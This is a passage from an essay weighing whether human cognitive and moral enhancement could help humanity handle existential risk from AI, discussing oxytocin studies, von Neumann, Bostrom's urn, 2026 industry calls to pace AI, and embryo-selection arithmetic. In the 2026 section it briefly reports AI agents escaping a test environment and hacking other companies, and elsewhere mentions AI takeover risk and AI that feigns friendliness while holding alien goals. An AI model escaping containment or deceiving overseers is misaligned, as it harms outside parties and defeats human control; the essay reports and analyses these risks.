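If reasoning is not enough, Persson and Savulescu's proposal depends on whether biology can do better. One of their early hopes was oxytocin, a hormone that seemed to make people more trusting. According to the review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to replicate that finding by 2015. The senior author of the original experiment then helped register a large replication, and in 2020 its researchers reported that they could no longer endorse the general claim that oxytocin increases trust.

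Other effects may be real. In *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, 180 adults judged imaginary situations after a nasal dose of oxytocin, a related hormone or a placebo. Those who took oxytocin felt more guilt and shame about intentional harm and were less willing to approve of harming someone for a greater good. It is debatable whether this was a moral improvement, because the same reluctance could stop a politician from starting a needless war but also from ordering a quarantine that would save millions.

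In *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026) tested methylphenidate (Ritalin), a drug that people take to think better. They gave 151 healthy adults methylphenidate, another drug or a placebo. Each person then rolled a die 25 times in private and reported the results, with a 50% chance of winning £1 on each roll. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but a group that reported winning much more than half the time must have contained some. The methylphenidate group was more honest than the placebo group, and the researchers found that better attention did not explain the difference. The result suggests that a drug can change moral behaviour, but not that thinking better makes people honest. Cheating over a few pounds is also very different from using a weapon of mass destruction.

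Brain stimulation has a similar limitation. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, it changes particular processes that contribute to moral behaviour, which can make people behave better in some situations and worse in others. Persson and Savulescu concede that effective methods of moral enhancement could take too long to develop.

Even an effective method of moral enhancement would have to reach the right people. In a passage quoted in the Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good?*, Persson and Savulescu say that safe moral enhancement should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because those who need it most are least likely to want it. The arithmetic supports them. If one person in a million is dangerous, a voluntary programme could treat 99% of humanity and leave the risk from malice almost unchanged, as long as the dangerous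 people were among the other 1%. *Too Clever for Our Own Good?* expresses the hope that untreated people would behave better among kinder neighbours, but such neighbours seem more likely to reduce ordinary selfishness than to stop a determined killer.

Compulsory moral enhancement raises further problems. Harris objects that goodness requires the freedom to do wrong, which Milton called being "free to fall", and he would not want to give up freedom even for survival. Persson and Savulescu answer that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most decent people do now. We do not usually call a kind person who could never bring themselves to torture anyone unfree. This is a fair reply to the worry that enhanced people would lack freedom, but it does not justify enhancing people against their will.

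The Oxford Uehiro Centre guest post *moral enhancement wont work* (2014) points out a more practical difficulty. Unenhanced people would have to design the programme, so their moral faults would shape its rules. Every country would also have to take part, although governments already struggle to agree on climate change. And a state with the power to alter its citizens' motives could use it to make them obedient. If that made tyranny permanent, the programme would itself have caused an existential catastrophe.

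These doubts weaken the case for moral enhancement, but the danger it was meant to address remains. If moral enhancement is impossible, Persson and Savulescu's premises give more reason to worry about cognitive enhancement.

### The child and the surgeon

Benson-Tilsen gives a simple version of the same worry, in which a three-year-old gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. *HIA and X-risk part 2* also explains why values might lag behind ability. A new theory can spread as soon as somebody thinks of it, but people need time to decide what they care about, notice where their actions conflict with it, and change. Persuading an AI researcher to give up a career takes patience and sympathy, which may have little to do with IQ.

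Benson-Tilsen's other essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues the opposite. On this view, good outcomes are narrow targets, because most ways of changing a body, a mind or a society make it worse. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. Good outcomes therefore need more ideas than bad ones, so extra intelligence should help more with the good ones. Benson-Tilsen also counts better values among these difficult targets.

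The surgeon and the house of cards both illustrate that it is easier to break something than to make it work. Persson and Savulescu infer that more knowledge is dangerous, while Benson-Tilsen infers that people need more of it. The right inference depends on how much destructive power people still lack. Extra intelligence may make the worst acts possible if they are still too difficult, but if people can already carry them out, it adds little to the danger and may add a lot to the defence.

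Suppose that a devastating weapon takes 10 difficult ideas, a reliable defence takes 15, and humanity has 8. If enhancement brings the total to 12, humanity gets the weapon without the defence. If it brings the total to 16, humanity gets both. A large gain therefore seems better than a small one, but humanity would still get the weapon before the defence. Its survival might then depend on how quickly it got from 10 ideas to 15 and on who had the weapon in the meantime.

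Benson-Tilsen also replies that most people do not want anyone to build something that could kill everybody, and that if enhancement reached them all, this majority would also become better at restraining the few who do. The argument depends on wide access, because if only a small group had access, that group could escape control. It works best against dangers that a majority can see and has time to stop. The majority may be unable to detect a lone attacker with a pathogen or respond in time.

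### The motives of enhanced people

Yudkowsky and Soares are less worried about the values of enhanced humans. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that such people would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. They say the cleverest people alive have the same basic concern for others as the rest of humanity, and they see no reason to expect modestly cleverer people to lose it. An AI, by contrast, could have motives that no human shares, even if it had learned to sound friendly.

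They expect the problems to be manageable if the enhanced people are visibly altruistic and charitable to begin with, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They do not claim that enhanced people would be safe in all circumstances, and they accept that fears of a power grab are reasonable.

The first condition depends on somebody choosing whom to enhance. That is possible for adults, but the genetic methods that Benson-Tilsen favours begin before birth, when a person's altruism can't yet be observed. Benson-Tilsen also assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it to good people seems unworkable and ethically fraught. Yudkowsky and Soares's reassurance therefore applies only to a small, chosen team of researchers, not to a whole population.

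Enhanced people might also differ from others for reasons unrelated to their brains. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that parents who use a controversial technology may be unusually reckless or eager to recruit their children to a cause. If other people persecuted those children, some might grow up with little loyalty to society. Enhanced people might also become overconfident from being the cleverest people around.

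Even if none of this happened, ordinary human motives would not reassure Persson and Savulescu, who think those motives are the problem. The two pairs of writers make different comparisons. An enhanced human is probably much safer than a superintelligence with alien goals, but could still be more dangerous than an unenhanced human with the same short-sighted loyalties.

### John von Neumann and preventive war

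The example of the mathematician John von Neumann casts doubt on the idea that great intelligence brings safe judgement. He helped to found game theory and worked on the design of the atomic bomb, and Yudkowsky and Soares use him as one of their measures of the highest human ability. He also reportedly wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. In a 1957 *Life* obituary, the journalist Clay Blair wrote that by 1950 von Neumann was saying that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

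Blair describes von Neumann's reasoning as cold. Von Neumann apparently thought the world had become too small for independent nations and needed a single government, which could not come about while Soviet communism ruled so much of it. He considered war with the Russians a matter of time, so he thought it better to fight while they had few bombs or none.

Someone who accepts those premises can reach the conclusion without a logical error. The weakest premise was that war was inevitable, and more than 75 years later it has not happened. This is evidence against that premise, though not proof, since the two sides came close to war more than once and may have been lucky. Someone in 1950 might have thought the chance of such a war was equally likely to be 90% or 20%. Having seen no war, that person should now think 20% is eight times as likely as 90%.

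The case shows that extraordinary ability does not guarantee caution about the largest risks, and that a person can recommend killing millions without malice. Von Neumann seems to have wanted a safer world, so screening out people who wish to destroy it would not have excluded him. Persson and Savulescu could say that he cared too little about the Russians who would die, while a forecaster might say that he was too sure of the future. One life is not enough evidence to tell which fault mattered more.

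One case also cannot show whether intelligence makes such views more or less common. Von Neumann had personal reasons to hate communism, since his family had fled Hungary during its brief communist regime in 1919. The evidence for his most famous remark is a journalist's report after his death, and von Neumann may have been exaggerating for effect. Other brilliant people disagreed with him. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government but hoped to reach it by agreement, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener publicly refused in 1947 to help develop guided missiles.

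People did not have to be geniuses to propose the idea, either. In August 1950 the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Harry Truman's government disowned the speech, and the United States never adopted the policy.

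## How institutions and incentives would direct the added intelligence

Von Neumann favored preventive war, but elected politicians decided American policy, so institutions can restrain clever people. They can also put clever people to work on something dangerous. Critics of enhancement who make this point argue that people use their abilities for whatever money, status and law encourage, so a society that rewards racing will race more effectively as its people become more able. These critics need not assume that enhanced people would be foolish or unkind.

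### Where the new talent would go

In a hypothetical society with 1,000 gifted people in AI, 900 make systems more capable, 50 work on safety, and 50 write and enforce the rules. If enhancement doubled their number and every job paid what it pays now, 1,800 would work on capabilities, 100 on safety, and 100 on rules. If the society instead enhanced nobody but changed its funding so that a tenth of the capabilities researchers moved to safety, 140 people would work on safety instead of 100, and 810 on capabilities instead of 1,800.

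Benson-Tilsen treats people's present choices as evidence of what enhanced people would choose. *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that people have kept joining large-scale AI development despite many public warnings. Enhanced children would grow up hearing the same warnings and seeing the same salaries. AI companies also have the money and organisation to seek them out once they reach working age, and might recruit more of them than a university or ministry could.

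By contrast, hardly anyone earns much from a benefit that arrives decades later and goes to everybody. Alignment research, giving up a career in AI capabilities and regulating AI all have such benefits. Benson-Tilsen thinks the problem reinforces itself because working for the long term, like a stag hunt, makes sense only if enough others join in. People who see fraud go unpunished have less reason to be honest. They may also come to expect little from the future, and so be more willing to gamble with it.

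Of the mechanisms Benson-Tilsen describes, the pull of money and status has the most evidence behind it, since it only extends a pattern that anyone can observe. This pull might be weaker for people with very rare ability, who can earn a good living in many fields and so can more easily turn down a job that seems wrong.

### Researchers who outrun the rules

If enhancement speeds up research more than regulation, as Benson-Tilsen expects, the damage might come suddenly once the gap passes a certain size. For example, an inspectorate that needs six months to examine a new AI method can keep up if researchers produce one every eight months. If enhancement then lets researchers produce a method every four months but cuts an inspection only to five, researchers will produce 30 methods in ten years and the inspectors will examine 24. The backlog will grow each year even though the inspectors work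 faster than before.

Regulators have other handicaps besides the time it takes to explain a danger. Legislators are busy with other matters and have to bargain over a response. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. AI companies can concentrate their lobbying on the few laws that affect them. Officials of ordinary ability might struggle to tell when a much cleverer researcher was mistaken, overconfident or lying.

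Governments can avoid some of this with rules that inspectors can enforce without understanding each method, such as a limit on computing power. Theorists with ordinary computers would escape that limit, though.

### Quarrels over enhancement, and a like-minded elite

Enhancement might cause conflict that distracts people from AI. Voters could spend years fighting over who should have it, and countries that disagreed about enhancement might find it harder to cooperate on other issues. A government that defied international pressure against enhancement might well defy a treaty on AI. Benson-Tilsen also worries that people without access would feel they had no say in the future and stop trying to influence it, even though their votes might be needed to restrain AI research.

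The enhanced people could form a close community and make the same mistakes as one another. If five ordinary advisers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time. Five enhanced advisers might each be right 90% of the time, but if they shared teachers and friends and always erred together, their majority would be right only 90% of the time. A government that replaced the first group with the second would get worse advice, even though each adviser was more intelligent. AI companies might try to recruit the whole community, and a public that trusted the community's unanimous opinion might let it build something disastrous.

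These two worries are more speculative than the one about salaries. Societies have absorbed other divisive technologies, and a large enhanced population spread across many countries and professions would probably disagree about as much as scientists do now. The danger of shared mistakes seems greatest among the first few thousand enhanced people, especially if they grew up together.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

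Better policy in one country could in principle address every mechanism described so far, but in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes a weakness that no single country can repair. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck rather than care.

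His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

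- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where countries' vital security interests conflict.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

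A more intelligent humanity would discover new technologies faster, including any dangerous ones. It might also have better detectives and diplomats, but greater intelligence would not by itself create an authority above states, and people would still want different things.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of vulnerability, and an AI race best fits the one in which a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so, or at least to risk it. His example begins in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. Bostrom then supposes that the physicists had instead found a 1% chance of ending all life, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. They would have wanted the whole world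 to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, so they might have gone ahead.

Nobody in this story is stupid or malicious. More intelligent physicists might settle the question in two years instead of ten, but greater intelligence would do much less to reduce the fear of Germany. Very able people also get such calculations wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

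The real history of the bomb supports Bostrom's point about institutions. Some of the world's most capable scientists foresaw the danger years ahead, and their warning helped start the race to build the bomb. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and, seeing the danger, urged fellow physicists not to publish on the subject. He later persuaded Einstein to help him warn President Roosevelt, and the American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. Many scientists joined the project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. When many of them later called for international control, they had little influence because politicians and generals now made the decisions.

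During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear weapons might annihilate them. Bostrom estimates that eliminating most of the weapons could also have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, settle the details and set up bodies to enforce it. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. More capable diplomats could shorten some of these stages, but they would still have to wait for elections and parliaments.

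Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also allows that a vulnerability can end when somebody invents an affordable protection. A more intelligent humanity might find such protections sooner, and weak institutions would then do less harm.

Bostrom thinks the only general remedy for lasting vulnerabilities is far stronger policing, which might require constant surveillance of everyone, together with effective global governance. But surveillance could protect a tyranny from revolt, and a world government that fell under a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative. He leaves open whether the remedy would be worth it. A society intelligent enough to build such a system would still need a way to prevent its abuse.

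### The calls to slow AI in 2026

In 2026 many of the people building advanced AI warned publicly that it might escape human control, so the year was a rough test of whether recognising a danger is enough to stop it. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and over 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They also wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools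 needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories asked for a way to slow automated AI research but did not ask anyone to use it yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises this caution because it allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about how great the danger was. Soares found the wording too soft. He remarked that if experts disagreed this way about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately.

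One reader of the letter used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so these shares probably understate the support, but many employees may still have seen no such danger.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told reporters that pacing AI development was in everyone's interest. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. But roughly 40% of the American stock market's value depended on expectations about AI, and politicians feared losing the lead to China.

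Companies and politicians also looked to each other to act. The employees had asked the government for help. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together on pacing themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei in effect replied that month in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to set common standards voluntarily, but warned that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax".

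Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to give independent evaluators the access that an employee has. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 30 November, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which proposes what a law should contain. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the main elements:

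- Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a powerful model or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a powerful new model to develop a stronger one.
- Companies would have to meet set safety standards before they advanced further.

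Some AI companies slowed down without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for a time, and Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These delays show that restraint is possible despite competition, but they were short. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out in November.

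### The companies' reasons, and their critics

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as people who want AI to advance faster.

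According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, critics complained that in February Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its AI model, Claude, helps to build the next. The filing presented this to investors as a possible competitive advantage, though the company also described the same process as a danger to the public.

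Anthropic has long defended its strategy, which it calls a "calculated bet" in a passage that the online magazine Lawfare quotes. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which good practice spreads because rivals compete for the same staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

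Whether the bet is good depends on how a careful company affects its rivals. In the invented example below, a careful company has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and competes with four others. If it left the race and nothing else changed, each of the four would have a 10% chance of causing one.

| The careful company | Risk from each rival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the race | 10% | 34% |
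| Stays, and rivals copy its safeguards | 8% | 31% |
| Stays, and rivals do not react | 10% | 37% |
| Stays, and rivals hurry to keep up | 12% | 42% |

Staying is worthwhile only if it lowers each rival's risk to about 9% or less. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's example spreads good practices but thinks it also encourages others to race. Nobody has measured either effect, so able and well-informed people can rationally disagree about the strategy. Each company also has an interest in believing that its presence helps.

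The warnings may also have been partly self-serving. Experts told the Associated Press, in the report the Los Angeles Times carried, that the companies seemed to want public favour and a hand in writing their own rules shortly before selling shares. That explanation fits Jacob Coxon less well. He resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that he denied his fears were a marketing stunt. His resignation shows that understanding a danger can change what one person does, but Anthropic could hire someone to replace him.

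The events of 2026 count against the hope that developers who understood the danger would stop. Many of them described it clearly and carried on, citing competition as a reason. But recognition of the danger was far from universal. The president denied it, most employees had not signed the letter, and Amodei thought that careful companies could manage it. Only four months passed between the letter and Amodei's legislative proposals, which is very little time to reach an international agreement. These events also don't show what a more intelligent humanity would have done. It might have reached agreement sooner or been further into the race.

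### Whether added intelligence could repair the institutions

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen answers the incentive objection by arguing that if society steers clever people into dangerous work, changing that is a hard problem, and hard problems need more brainpower. People also have few chances to experiment with national government, because each country has only one and changes it slowly, so they have to work out much of the design in advance.

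Greater intelligence could help with part of the problem. "Pacing the Frontier" said that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI. For example, rival countries need a way to check each other's AI projects without exposing their secrets, and more intelligent people might invent one sooner. Nuclear disarmament is a less encouraging case, because the superpowers could not agree to it even though everyone understood the basic idea. Redesigning an institution also requires the consent of people who profit from the present design. And enhanced people would start their careers under today's incentives, before they had redesigned any institutions.

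A second reply is that intelligence would make the world richer. Benson-Tilsen expects this to weaken the motive to gamble on AI and to give society more patience and more money for monitoring research and negotiating treaties. A richer society could also offer gifted children better schools and more friends of their own ability. Benson-Tilsen suspects that bullying and boredom now push some of them, perhaps anywhere from 4% to 40%, towards building AI. The essay cites the long historical trend towards better health, more liberty and less war as evidence that abundance improves people's aims.

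Abundance would weaken only one of Amodei's three reasons for continuing to develop AI, namely its benefits. A rich country can still fear that an authoritarian rival will develop it first. Wealth also funds the race. The societies that spend the most on AI are already among the richest in history, and the long trend that Benson-Tilsen cites did not keep them from starting.

Benson-Tilsen's third reply is that enhancement open to everyone would strengthen the majority that restrains a reckless few. A more capable majority could write better laws and catch more of those who broke them, which would help with the first feature of Bostrom's default condition, weak policing within states. It would help much less with the second, weak governance between states. A national majority can ban a project at home, but it cannot pass laws for a rival country, and it may support its own country's project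 if it fears that rival. Companies with billions at stake also follow every clause of a bill, and more intelligence would not give most voters the same reason to pay attention.

Finally, Benson-Tilsen doubts the sincerity of some critics, arguing that anyone who believes society reliably turns new ability into harm should spend all their time finding out why and fixing it, and that few of them do. But the critics could be right about society even if they did nothing to improve it, and some do work on the problem. Bostrom tries to explain it in his paper, and campaigners for AI laws are trying to change the incentives directly.

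The reply does raise a good question about whether reform or enhancement should come first. If incentives determine what people do with new ability, reforms are most valuable before enhancement, which then multiplies their effect. In the society with 1,000 gifted people, if a tenth of the capabilities researchers moved to safety before the talent doubled, 280 people would work on safety instead of 100.

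## Whether enhancement could come in time to matter

Reforming institutions before raising intelligence makes sense only if there is time to do both. A child conceived today will start doing research around 2050, and some well-informed people expect AI to match the best human experts around 2030. Bostrom's conclusion that a more intelligent humanity would be better prepared is of little use if superintelligence arrives before the more intelligent people are old enough to contribute.

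### What choosing an embryo can add

Embryo selection is the one genetic method already on sale. A laboratory takes a few cells from each of a couple's IVF embryos and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of small genetic effects to predict a trait. The couple then implants the embryo with the best score. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the average gain is roughly

gain in IQ points = k × 15 × √(h/2)

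Here k is how far the best embryo in a group is above the average one, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and h is the share of people's differences in IQ that the score captures. The formula halves h because embryos from the same parents vary genetically only about half as much as unrelated people.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among one couple's embryos, which corresponds to an h of 50%. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that they found an average gain of 11.5 points from selecting among ten embryos.

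Actual scores are much weaker. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* relies on a large sibling study suggesting that a score could explain at most 14% of the differences in IQ. The best score available in 2022 explained 4.9%. Even at the 14% ceiling, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 6 IQ points, less than the 8 points by which a person's results typically differ between two sittings of a test.

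| Embryos to choose from | Gain if h is 50% | Gain if h is 14% | Gain if h is 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

An IVF cycle typically yields about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis based mostly on the science of 2016 and 2017. With the genetic scores available then, choosing among ten embryos would in theory have added about 3 IQ points, but the analysis estimated a gain of only 0.4 to 0.7 points after allowing for these losses and for how few embryos real patients had.

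A gain of 30 IQ points, the low end of strong enhancement, would require selecting from well over 10,000 embryos, even on Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 assumption. They expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

Small gains could still matter at the top of the IQ range if enough people used the method. If a tenth of all children gained 6 points, the average would rise by only 0.6 points, but about 40% more people would score above 160. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use it, because IVF is so burdensome.

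### What companies sell in 2026

*Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics advertised in the New York subway in autumn 2025 with the slogan "Have a smarter baby", and that a scientist at a rival company, Herasight, said customers could raise their children's IQ by up to 9 points. Herasight says it has the world's most powerful genetic predictor of cognitive ability. If 14% is the true ceiling, a gain of 9 points requires about 50 embryos, though the ceiling may be too low if the sibling study used poor intelligence tests.

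Nucleus's own marketing gives a smaller figure. A sample report card on its website shows a predicted IQ of "+2 points", according to *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026). Nucleus charges about $40,000 for a plan that includes IVF. Another company, Orchid, charges $2,500 per embryo on top of the cost of an IVF cycle, around $15,000.

In December 2025, two committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening of embryos was unproven and that clinics should not use it yet. Nucleus replies that it relies on validated, peer-reviewed research. In Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, the Princeton sociologist Sam Trejo explains that people with similar genes often live in the same places and have similar incomes, so a score can include effects of wealth that look like effects of biology. Embryos from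 one couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of the score is useless for choosing between them. Scores also work badly for people without European ancestry.

### What strong enhancement would need

To get gains of 30 points or more, scientists would have to repeat the selection many times. In iterated embryo selection, they would take stem cells from the best-scoring embryos, turn these into eggs and sperm within about six months, and combine them to make new embryos for the next round. Nobody would be born until the last round, so several generations of selection would fit into a few years. If every round added 6 points, five rounds would add 30 points in two and a half years, though later rounds would probably add less as the embryos became more alike.

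Biologists can't yet do iterated embryo selection with human cells. Most of the progress towards growing eggs from stem cells has been in mice and rats, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gave a timeline of more than ten years, possibly decades, for iterated selection. The children would also be less closely related to the parents who raised them, because avoiding inbreeding takes many donors. Nobody knows whether genetic scores that predict small differences among ordinary people would still work for combinations of genes that no human has ever had.

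Gene editing would not depend on how many embryos a couple has, but each edit adds very little. For most traits, scientists also know which genes predict the trait without knowing which ones cause it. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported that they had edited early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than earlier attempts caused. The study's leader, quoted by D'Agostino, said the technique isn't ready for reproduction. Every developed country also bans or tightly restricts editing embryos that will become children, according to Mother Jones (2026).

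In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guessed that with roughly $200 million to $1 billion, researchers could have a strong genetic enhancement method in five to ten years. A sceptical reader guessed 50 years, expecting regulators to wait until a first, lightly modified generation had grown up healthy before allowing larger changes. Neither guess has much evidence behind it, but the sceptic's reasoning fits how governments usually treat medical experiments on children.

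The children would then need 20 to 25 years to grow up, according to a commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026), although a few prodigies would start work sooner. If a strong method became available between 2031 and 2036, the first enhanced researchers would begin work between about 2052 and 2062. On the sceptic's estimate, they would begin in the 2070s or later. The first group would probably be small, and only some would choose to work on alignment.

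### Methods for adults

A method that worked on adults would avoid most of this delay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it very uncertain whether any will succeed, though they say biotechnology researchers have told them of promising approaches. Nobody has shown that a drug, implant or gene therapy can raise a healthy adult's intelligence by close to 30 points. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), described nearly all such methods as experimental, and their use for large gains remains experimental.

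In *FAQ*, a 2026 reply to people who think AI will come too soon for genetic methods to matter, Benson-Tilsen explains why methods for enhancing adults may be no faster. Adult brains are much less flexible than children's, and the skull and blood-brain barrier make them hard to reach. Geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, but researchers testing a new brain implant have to wait perhaps a year for a result from one volunteer. Animals are little help, because no good test of animal intelligence carries over to humans. Researchers would therefore need many slow experiments, one after another.

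Benson-Tilsen would gladly join a Manhattan Project-scale programme to enhance adult intelligence if one existed. No such programme exists, so the case for a fast way to enhance adults depends on a discovery that nobody has made.

### How long AI may take

Forecasts of AI vary by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade.

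The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both groups answered in April and May, before the most striking mathematical results of the autumn, and similar panels had badly underestimated AI in the past.

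Mother Jones reports that Benson-Tilsen gives odds of around 20% by 2050 for what the magazine describes as an AGI deciding that humans are in the way. This is not quite a forecast of when AGI will exist, but the figure is low by the standards of people who worry about AI, and it helps explain why Benson-Tilsen works on a method that takes a generation.

If Patel's forecast is right, AI will overtake human experts before any strongly enhanced child is born. On the panel's forecasts, the oldest would be about 18 in 2050. Superintelligence could come some years after the milestone the panel considered, and the median expert presumably sees a fair chance of a later date. Enhancement might therefore just arrive in time, but only if the slower forecasts are right and somebody starts funding it soon.

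### A halt long enough for children to grow up

If short forecasts are right, governments would have to stop AI development for decades for enhancement to help with superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known supporters of enhancement, agree. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. They don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against the AI companies, so they want those companies shut down first, and they invite people who dislike human enhancement to support the shutdown anyway.

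If enhanced researchers begin work in the 2050s and need ten or twenty years to solve alignment, the halt has to last until the 2060s or 2070s. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). That delay would be far longer than any pause AI companies have tried, but in 2040 the first strongly enhanced children would be only about three to eight years old.

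A world that could keep up an AI halt for 40 years would already have much of the competence that enhancement was meant to supply. It would have persuaded rival governments to give up a great military and economic advantage, checked that they did so, and kept the agreement going through many changes of leader. Unenhanced researchers would also have those 40 years to work on alignment. Enhancement would then be useful mainly for ending the halt sooner, or for solving alignment if they never could.

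### Why Benson-Tilsen works on it anyway

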